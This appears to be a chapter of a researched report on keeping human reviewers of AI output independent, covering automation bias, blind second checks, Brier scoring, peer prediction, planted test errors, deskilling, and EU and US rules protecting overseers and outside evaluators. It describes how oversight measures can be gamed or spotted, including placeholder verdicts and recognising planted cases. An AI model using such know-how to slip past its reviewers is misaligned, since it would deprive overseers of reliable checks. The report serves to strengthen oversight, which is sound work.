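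Designs that force people to think before accepting an AI's recommendation don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions (n = 373) in which three such designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy hard thinking.

Experts move toward a machine's answer even after forming their own. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathology experts' unaided estimates of the share of tumor cells in tissue images with their estimates after AI advice. On a scale where 0 means keeping one's own estimate and 1 means adopting the AI's, the average was 0.51. At that average, an expert who first estimated 40% and saw the AI suggest 60% would end up near 50%. The experts moved toward the advice whether it made their estimates better or worse. An employer who wants an independent opinion therefore has to keep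 the estimate an expert makes before seeing the AI's, as well as the final one.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the best trial of whether to show people an AI's analysis before or after they answer. In it, 70 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first and then saw it scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did better by 8.9 percentage points. The AI alone scored 87%, so relying on it usually helped. The trial doesn't show which group would have caught more of the AI's mistakes.

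Among doctors who followed the instructions, judging first added 92 seconds, or 15%, to cases that otherwise took about ten and a half minutes. The AI also has to answer before it sees the doctor's opinion, because otherwise it tends to repeat that opinion.

A reviewer in a hurry can defeat the practice by entering a placeholder verdict. If the machine approves 95% of cases, for example, she can enter "approve" every time without reading anything and rarely have to change it. Asking for a reason specific to the case makes this harder but takes more time. Scoring her first verdict for accuracy also helps, but scoring it for agreement with the machine would only teach her to predict the machine's verdict.

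### A second reviewer who hasn't seen the first answer

Many forensic laboratories have a second examiner verify each match, often knowing what the first examiner concluded. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, argue that this tends to reinforce errors while appearing to confirm the result. They want laboratories to hide the first conclusion from the second examiner or drop the practice.

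*Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison* compared real cases in which the second examiner could see the first one's answer with cases in which they couldn't. The odds that the two examiners would disagree about the strength of the evidence were about five times as large when the second couldn't see the answer. For example, if examiners disagreed in 5% of cases when the second could see it, they would disagree in about 21% when the second couldn't.

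Some of the extra disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency, so it doesn't prove that blind checks are more accurate. Scurich and Albright call for more research on how well the checks work. But without the disagreement, nobody would have a reason to look again. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, completed 40 blind checks of firearms cases between 2015 and 2018, and in eight of them the two examiners reached different conclusions. They settled all eight by discussion, which takes little extra work, but the more senior or more confident examiner may have won. Sending the case to a third person who has seen neither answer would avoid this.

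### Scoring by outcomes

Giving reviewers a target for how often they agree with the machine rewards them for repeating its answers. An employer can remove that reward by scoring reviewers against the correct answer once it is known, as baseball did with its umpires.

She will often be unsure, so it makes sense to ask her for a probability. The employer then needs a *proper scoring rule*, which is a rule that gives her the best expected score when she reports what she really believes. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known one for weather forecasts in 1950. Suppose she reports a probability q that the AI's output is correct. Her penalty is (1 − q)² if it is correct and q² if it is wrong. If she really believes the probability is p, her expected penalty is

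p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

She can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if she reports q = p. A reviewer who is 70% sure that the output is correct expects a penalty of 0.21 if she says so. If she claims to be certain, perhaps to please her employer, she expects 0.30, and if she says 50% she expects 0.25. Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between her report and the result, she would expect 0.42 for honestly reporting 70% and only 0.30 for claiming certainty.

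A proper scoring rule can still reward copying. If a machine is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who reports 95% on every case without reading any of them has an expected penalty of 0.0475. A reviewer who works alone, is right 90% of the time and reports 90% has an expected penalty of 0.09. To counter this, an employer can score the verdict a reviewer records before she sees the output. For her final verdict, it can pay her only for improving on the penalty that a constant report of 95% would incur. She then earns nothing by copying and gains only by knowing which outputs are more likely to be wrong.

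There is some evidence that paying people for accuracy makes them less deferential to AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) concludes from three experiments that such payments made people more likely to override AI advice, which improved their accuracy. They were still less willing to say "I don't know" than people who had no AI advice. The participants were answering questions, though, not reviewing an AI's work as a job.

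Reviewers can raise their outcome scores by avoiding hard cases, as some heart surgeons did, so the employer should assign cases at random. Reviewers can also avoid giving definite answers. Scurich and Albright describe a 2023 test in which firearms examiners compared a sample with bullets that had all come from a different gun. On the three difficult bullets, 48% of answers were "inconclusive". False matches made up 19% of all answers on those bullets but 37% of the definite ones, so the examiners' apparent accuracy depended on how the test treated "inconclusive". Brier's rule settles this by treating "I can't tell" as a probability estimate of 50%, with a penalty of 0.25.

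An employer can also undermine a good scoring rule by giving a bonus only to the top scorer, because a reviewer who has fallen behind then does best to gamble on extreme probabilities.

The main difficulty is finding out the truth. A lender may wait a year to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. When the outcome will never be known, experts can examine a random sample of cases thoroughly, but their time is expensive and they may be wrong too.

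### When nobody knows the answer

*Peer prediction* is a family of methods for rewarding informative reports without ground truth. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced it in 2005. The methods reward a reviewer based on how their reports compare with a colleague's, but are designed to avoid rewarding everyone for giving the popular answer.

One version bases two reviewers' pay on how often they agree on the same case, minus how often their answers match on different cases. Suppose 80% of outputs are fine and 20% are faulty. Suppose also that two honest reviewers are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, and that an AI labels the same outputs and calls 80% of them fine.

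| What both reviewers do | Answers match on same case | Answers match on different cases | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 82% | 62% | 0.20 |
| Always say "fine" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Copy the AI's label | 100% | 68% | 0.32 |

If reviewers were rewarded simply for agreeing, they would do best by always saying "fine". Peer prediction gives them no reward for this, because their answers carry no information about particular cases. But it rewards them more for copying the AI than for honest work, because it rewards anything that makes two reviewers' answers vary together, and copying the same AI does this better than careful reading.

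An employer who uses peer prediction has to hide the AI's output and keep reviewers from consulting other models. Even then, reviewers could all end up judging by something easy to see, such as length. The method also penalizes a reviewer who notices a flaw that everyone else misses, though she may be the most valuable person on the team. It requires at least two people to judge some of the same cases, and the employer may learn more by having an expert settle their disagreements.

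### Planted errors

A reviewer who meets few real errors may stop looking for them. Airport screeners face an extreme form of this problem, since hardly any passenger carries a bomb, and people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, software that adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When a screener reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was planted. The screener then checks the bag's real contents with the false image removed.

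*Threat Image Projection*, a page on the US Transportation Security Administration's website in 2009, describes using the results to evaluate individual officers and plan their training. In the European Union, screeners who score below a threshold must have extra training. The projected images both measure screeners' attention and help maintain it, because screeners see threats more often.

It takes many plants to measure one person's detection rate. Suppose a reviewer catches 60 of 100 planted errors. The standard error is

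√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049

If a reviewer catches 60 of 100 planted cases, her true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%, based on a 95% confidence interval. If she catches 50 of 100 the next year, the drop could easily be chance. Halving the margin of error to 5 points would take about 370 planted cases. A reviewer who sees 50 cases a day, with one in 50 planted, needs 100 working days to see 100 planted ones.

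Airport screening has similar limits. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analyzed about 1.2 million planted threat images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first impression. For scores that have consequences for the screener, they recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 images in half a year.

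The scores did predict how well screeners found real objects. The airport also tested screeners by sending people through security with hidden weapons and dummy bombs, and screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of passing. But screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the hidden objects, so an employer shouldn't assume that someone who catches 90% of planted errors catches 90% of real ones.

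### How staff learn to spot the plants

Screeners can sometimes tell that an image is fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were far more common when the software placed the threat among loose items in a tray (65%) than in a bag (8%). The researchers warn that screeners might start to look for such flaws instead of threats.

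Screeners can also memorize the images. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average score rose over the four years, although the airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year. Screeners may have become better at their jobs or just more familiar with the images, and the data can't show which.

The crime laboratory in Houston, which disguises test cases as police evidence, has learned a lot about making them convincing. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts completed 901 of these cases and identified 51 as tests. They recognized some because the handwriting on the form was too neat for a police officer. One analyst noticed fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody using it would have put their hands. Another examiner thought a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly identified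 it as a test, though she had never handled it before.

The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for spotting a test and charges them a dollar for a wrong guess. This helps the laboratory see what to fix, but it also made analysts unusually alert to the program. Hundl and colleagues report no analytical errors in the 901 cases. One result looked like an error because an analyst found methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine, but the analyst was right. The staff who prepared the sample had contaminated it.

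Planted mistakes would be more convincing to people who review AI output if they were real mistakes the machine had made on earlier cases. An invented mistake may not resemble the machine's own, and reviewers would learn to tell the difference. Someone also has to remove each planted mistake before it reaches a patient or a student. Reviewers could raise their detection rate by flagging everything, so the employer needs to count false alarms too. Planted mistakes test only for kinds of mistake that someone already knows about, so a high score is weak evidence that reviewers would catch a new kind.

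At Houston, about 5% of the work is test cases. Most materials cost little, apart from blood samples, but Hundl and colleagues estimate that running a test-case program takes at least two full-time employees.

### Practice without the machine

None of this restores a skill that a reviewer has lost. One remedy is to have people do some of the work unaided, as pilots do. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allow. But automation mainly erodes pilots' ability to diagnose problems, which an hour of flying by hand may not exercise. AI reviewers would likewise need to practice working out hard cases without the machine, not just filling in the form.

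There is no established remedy for deskilling caused by AI. Regularly working without AI, the simplest candidate, may not be enough. Doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study did almost half their procedures without it, and if AI caused the drop in their unaided detection rate, that practice didn't prevent it. The Norwegian trial removed the AI completely and didn't test a program of practice. Go professionals, who compare their own choices with a program's, may be a better model, but they are unusually motivated.

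Unaided practice can harm the people whose cases the reviewer practices on. At the detection rates in the Swedish breast-screening trial, a hospital that read 1,000 women's scans without AI to keep its doctors in practice might miss one or two cancers that it would have found with AI. The hospital can avoid this by running the AI after the doctor has recorded a verdict, or by using old scans with known results. Old scans also allow immediate feedback, but doctors may try less hard when no patient depends on the result.

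People may also practice with a machine they aren't supposed to have, as some of the programmers did in Shen and Tamkin's early pilot.

### Rotating reviewers and changing measures

Rotation within a day is meant to prevent fatigue. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study usually changed position about every 20 minutes, but the study didn't test whether this helped. Anthropic's experiment with coding testers suggests it might, because the testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session. The experiment doesn't show how long a break would have to be.

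Rotating reviewers every few months or years is meant to keep them from growing too comfortable with what they review. Accounting has the most experience with this. American law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to hand over to someone else after five years, and research on whether this improves audits is mixed. A new auditor is less attached to the client but also knows less about it. In AI oversight, a replacement may also have absorbed the same standards as the previous reviewer if both have spent years with the same model. Rotating people between work with and without the AI seems more promising, but that is a guess.

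Changing the metric makes it harder to learn one trick and repeat it. The comparison of law schools with business schools suggests that several competing metrics influence people less than a single dominant one. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy images once the average detection rate approaches 90%. Neither source shows that varying a metric protects anyone's judgment.

Too much variation also leaves people unsure what their job is. In the grading workshops, Faas and colleagues found that participants wanted a clear understanding of their tasks and responsibilities. An employer could keep the aim the same, such as catching wrong marks, and change only the test cases and their timing. Reviewers would then have less to memorize, and they wouldn't have to guess what counts, as they would with secret criteria.

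### One process and its cost

Suppose ten reviewers check 2,000 yes-or-no decisions by an AI each week, at 10 minutes each. That takes 333 hours. A process that combines the better-supported practices might work like this:

1. The AI answers each case. A reviewer then records her own verdict and a probability before she sees its answer.
2. If they disagree, the case goes to a second reviewer who has seen neither answer.
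3. Second reviewers also judge 100 randomly chosen cases on which the first reviewer and the AI agreed, to look for mistakes they share.
4. Each week, 40 extra cases contain mistakes that the AI has made before.
5. Each reviewer spends an hour a week on old cases with confirmed answers and no AI, then sees how she did.
6. Every few months, reviewers switch to a different type of case and the employer replaces the planted ones.

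Any bonus depends on Brier's rule, applied to first verdicts on cases with confirmed answers, and never on agreement with the AI.

If the AI errs on 5% of cases and the reviewers independently err on 10%, they will disagree on 14%, or 280 a week. The trial by Everett and colleagues suggests that judging first would add about a minute and a half per case. Software cases are easier to fake than blood samples, so one full-time employee might be enough to prepare the planted cases.

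| Task | Extra hours per week |
|---|---|
| Recording a verdict first | 50 |
| Second review of 280 disputed cases | 47 |
| Second review of 100 agreed cases | 17 |
| Reviewing 40 planted cases | 8 |
| Preparing and tracking planted cases | 35 |
| Practice on old cases | 10 |
| **Total** | **167** |

The process takes 50% more time, which requires nearly five more full-time employees. If it turned reviewers whose errors correlated with the AI's at 0.5 into fully independent ones, they would notice 90 of the AI's 100 weekly errors instead of about 25. Each extra error noticed would therefore take about two and a half hours of work, which would be worthwhile for errors that send patients home too early but not for misplaced commas. This estimate is optimistic, because no trial has shown that these practices together make reviewers fully independent.

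The planted cases would give a fair estimate of the whole team's detection rate within three weeks. Estimating one reviewer's rate to within 10 percentage points would take about six months, because each reviewer would see only four planted cases a week, so managers shouldn't discipline anyone over a few misses.

The process could also wear people out. Participants in the grading workshops found checking every test frustrating, and were happier when they looked for the AI's particular weaknesses or made sure borderline students got a fair mark. An employer could apply the first three steps to a random fifth of the cases and let reviewers use their own methods on the rest, which would reduce the extra time to about 76 hours a week. The sample would still show whether reviewers were starting to share the AI's mistakes, but most of the mistakes would be in the other four fifths.

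## Do laws and institutions protect overseers who disagree?

An employer is unlikely to spend 50% more time on review unless it values catching the additional errors or a law requires it to. Many laws and policies call for human review of AI, but most require only that a capable person take part, and few address what happens to a reviewer who objects.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022), the technology-policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green found two flaws. First, the evidence suggested that people mostly couldn't do what the policies asked, such as recognize when an algorithm was wrong. Second, requiring oversight anyway gave agencies a false sense of security, which let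 them adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm.

Green would put the burden on institutions instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

One reply is that overseers fail because of their working conditions, which employers can change. Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight imply this. The call workers in Allegheny County followed wrong risk scores less often than right ones, which shows that people can sometimes oversee effectively. Under Green's proposal, an agency could present such cases as its evidence. The legal scholar Johann Laux argued in 2023 that oversight should be designed on the assumption that overseers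 may be incompetent or badly motivated, and should include safeguards such as collective decisions.

Timing is a harder problem for Green's proposal, because approval happens before an agency adopts the system. If reviewers' judgment declines over several years, evidence from the first month won't reveal it, so the agency would need to repeat the test. The proposal also covers only governments, and many overseers work for private companies.

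### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for a high-risk system between the *provider*, which develops it, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and override or stop it. Article 26, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

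Neither article covers how employers score or pay overseers. A lawyer could argue that a reviewer who loses her bonus for overriding the machine has only formal authority. The employer could reply that Article 26 preserves an employer's freedom to organize its own resources.

The Act may also apply to the score because its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers. An employer that used such a system to grade its reviewers would need a person to oversee the grading. It would also have to tell the reviewers about the system beforehand, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. But a simple count of how often each reviewer agrees with the machine can create the same pressure, and it probably isn't an AI system under the Act's definition.

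When AI is used to identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 normally requires two competent people to verify each match separately. This resembles the blind second check that some crime laboratories use, but the article doesn't explicitly require that the second person not know the first one's answer. National or EU law can waive the two-person requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities.

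### Awareness of automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that it gives the duty to address that bias only to providers. Providers control the screen and the instructions, but deployers control workload, training and the consequences of a decision, which also affect automation bias. They argue that deployers should share the duty, although Article 26, which sets out deployers' obligations, doesn't mention the bias.

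Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that providers may try to meet the duty just by giving notice. A line about automation bias in the manual would probably do little, since even doctors trained in AI followed its wrong advice. They would read the article as requiring measures that actually reduce the bias. Such measures could go too far, because an interface that makes people suspicious of every output would lead them to reject good ones.

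Proving a violation would be difficult. One bad approval can't show that a reviewer defers too much, and re-creating her working conditions in an experiment would be expensive. Often nobody knows the right answer either. In an example from Laux and Ruschemeier, the provider of a hiring system considers it unfair if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%, and the overseer approves the list. She may have deferred to the system, or she may reasonably have decided that a difference of one person doesn't make the list unfair.

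They expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine what overseers knew about the bias and how quickly they approved each case. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares two ways to check oversight in advance: using a checklist and testing real overseers. The checklist takes far less time and money but may pass oversight that doesn't work.

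### When the duties begin

The duties for the Act's listed high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

| High-risk system | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| New systems for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | From December 2, 2027 |
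| New systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | From August 2, 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By August 2, 2030 |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

A private bank that starts using a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes the system's design would never have to meet these duties. The same regulation weakened a general duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, and now they have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge.

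### A law against punishing reviewers

EU whistleblower rules protect people who report breaches of the AI Act, but a reviewer who overrides a machine is usually disagreeing about a case rather than reporting a breach. A law about couriers and taxi drivers protects that kind of disagreement most clearly.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers companies that organize work through an app or website and use software to monitor workers or make decisions about them. About 43 million people in the EU work through such platforms, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The directive allows only a person to suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must also have enough staff to oversee automated decisions, and those staff must have the authority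 to override them. Article 10 protects these overseers from dismissal, discipline and "other adverse treatment" for doing this job.

If software flags a driver for fraud and a reviewer reinstates him after examining his trips, the directive forbids the platform from punishing the reviewer for it. Losing a bonus could count as adverse treatment, so it might be illegal to tie bonuses to a target for upholding the software's decisions. The directive is too new for courts to have settled this.

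A reviewer may still struggle to prove why she lost her job. When a driver presents facts suggesting that a platform dismissed him for using his rights under the directive, the platform normally has to prove that it had another reason. The directive doesn't extend this rule to reviewers, so if a platform says it fired a reviewer for working slowly, she may have to prove otherwise, unless national law helps her. But platforms risk fines for violating Article 10 of up to 4% of worldwide annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher.

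Most EU countries have not yet written the directive into national law. The deadline was December 2, 2026, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) takes this count from Stawiska's EUobserver report, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (2026). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and a few already had laws covering parts of the directive. In Germany, the chamber that represents the states was still asking the government for a draft bill this autumn, according to *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026). In countries without such a law, reviewers generally can't use the directive against a private employer, because a directive binds governments.

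The directive may also help some of the people who rate AI answers. It covers work done entirely online, so raters in the EU who find tasks through a platform could count as platform workers. They would then be entitled to know what the platform's software monitors and to get written reasons if the platform refused to pay them, which would make it easier to challenge a rejected rating. But Article 10 protects people who oversee the platform's decisions about workers, and raters judge AI answers.

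### What protection changes

A reviewer who expects three times as much blame for a wrong override as for a missed error has to be more than 75% sure that the machine is wrong before she overrides it. If a law against reprisal removes two thirds of the blame for a wrong override, she has to be just over 50% sure.

Legal protection changes how sure an overseer has to be before she disagrees with the machine, but not how well she judges the case. If she has come to share the machine's standards, or has lost the skill to recognize its mistakes, she might think there is a 5% chance that it is wrong in a case where it plainly is. She would then approve its output with or without legal protection, even though nobody had pressured her.

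Protection is therefore most useful to people like the former naviHealth coordinators, who still disagreed with the predictions but feared for their jobs. But protection could also make it harder to remove a reviewer whose overrides are usually wrong, unless the law lets employers act on evidence of poor accuracy.

### When a score counts as the decision

A company may try to avoid rules on automated decisions by pointing to a person who approves the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice limited this defense in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but the bureau gave only a general explanation, citing trade secrecy.

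EU data protection law generally forbids decisions that rely solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. The German credit bureau SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision because it only supplied a score to the lender. The German court that first heard the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants could lose legal protection, because the bureau could say that it decided nothing, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

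The ruling depends on how people use a score, so a loan officer's approval of each result may not be enough. A company that required its staff to agree with a score 99% of the time would create evidence that they drew strongly on it. High agreement without such a requirement would be weaker evidence. It is also unclear how the ruling applies when one company both produces the score and employs the reviewer.

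These rights belong to the loan applicant. A lender could comply by explaining its decisions and letting applicants contest them, but still discipline an officer who overrode the score too often.

### Rules that name a clinician

American health insurance rules often specify who must make a decision. In Medicare Advantage, a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise must review a denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The insurer must also consider the individual patient's circumstances. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that software could help predict how long a patient would need care after a hospital stay, but that the prediction alone could not justify ending that care.

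Some states have similar laws. Since January 2025, California has required a physician or other qualified professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, even if the insurer uses AI. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review denials based on medical necessity individually, to use independent medical judgment, and not to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

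Arizona's wording comes closest to requiring independent judgment, but it would be hard to enforce. A director who signs a denial after a minute with the file may have judged an easy case independently, or may not have exercised independent judgment at all. Such rules also apply to the person who signs the denial and can miss the people who prepare the case, such as naviHealth's coordinators.

An older federal rule bars most employer health plans from basing a claims reviewer's hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal on how likely she is to support denying benefits. The rule doesn't cover Medicare Advantage. It also might not prohibit targets for how often reviewers agree with software, because the software sometimes recommends approval.

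A legislature could adapt this rule to AI oversight by barring employers from basing pay or discipline on how often a reviewer agrees with the system. Employers could still score reviewers by outcomes or by how many planted errors they find. Reviewers would have one less reason to copy the system, and those who are bad at the job would not be protected. The ban would not prevent automation bias or loss of skill.

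### Terms for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators of AI companies depend mainly on contracts for their protection. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff members employee-like access, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The two companies' announcements describe these terms:

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
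|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

METR's terms at Anthropic look stronger, especially on access, but Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Even "narrow" redactions can remove a lot, as they did from METR's November assessment, though METR could tell readers that important evidence was missing.

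METR had already developed ways of telling readers about evidence they could not see. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR saw five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark each conclusion that drew on this private material. In a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR examined the companies' most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR states in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, apart from the omissions it noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, though readers still have to trust its judgment of what was important.

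The evaluators also depend on the companies for access. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported tests of early versions of its models by outside evaluators using their own methods, but it chooses the evaluators. METR lists most of its model assessments as partnerships with the developer. The exceptions are its assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models, which it did without company involvement. Those models' weights are public, so an evaluator doesn't need permission to test them. But testing a public model can't show how its developer uses AI internally, which was the subject of METR's November assessment of Anthropic.

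An evaluator that wants access to a company's next closed model has a reason to avoid offending the company, even if it takes no payment. It might soften a conclusion or agree to delay a finding until after a model's release. METR's disclosure about the redactions shows that evaluators don't always give in to this pressure. A law guaranteeing access for qualified evaluators would reduce it.

### Lessons from bank examiners

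Anthropic compared the METR team to resident bank examiners, government supervisors who work inside large banks. The main difference is that examiners have legal powers. They can demand records, and a bank can't end an examination because it dislikes the findings.

Even so, an examiner may lack protection from her own employer. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York fired Carmen Segarra, one of its examiners at Goldman Sachs, in 2012. She sued, saying her superiors had wanted her to change her finding that Goldman had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied firing her for that reason. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2014, partly because the whistleblower law covered only violations of a law or regulation, and Segarra had relied on Fed guidance. The court didn't decide whether her finding was correct.

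Legal powers also don't guarantee that examiners will want to challenge a bank. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. He found that staff were afraid to speak up and that supervisors had grown too deferential to the banks. Better protection might have helped staff who were afraid, but it would have done less for supervisors who had come to see risks as the banks did.

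AI evaluators who spend months inside one company could develop the same habit, however good their contract is. A second team could test for this by examining the same evidence without knowing the first team's conclusions. The company would have to agree to give that team access to the unredacted evidence too.
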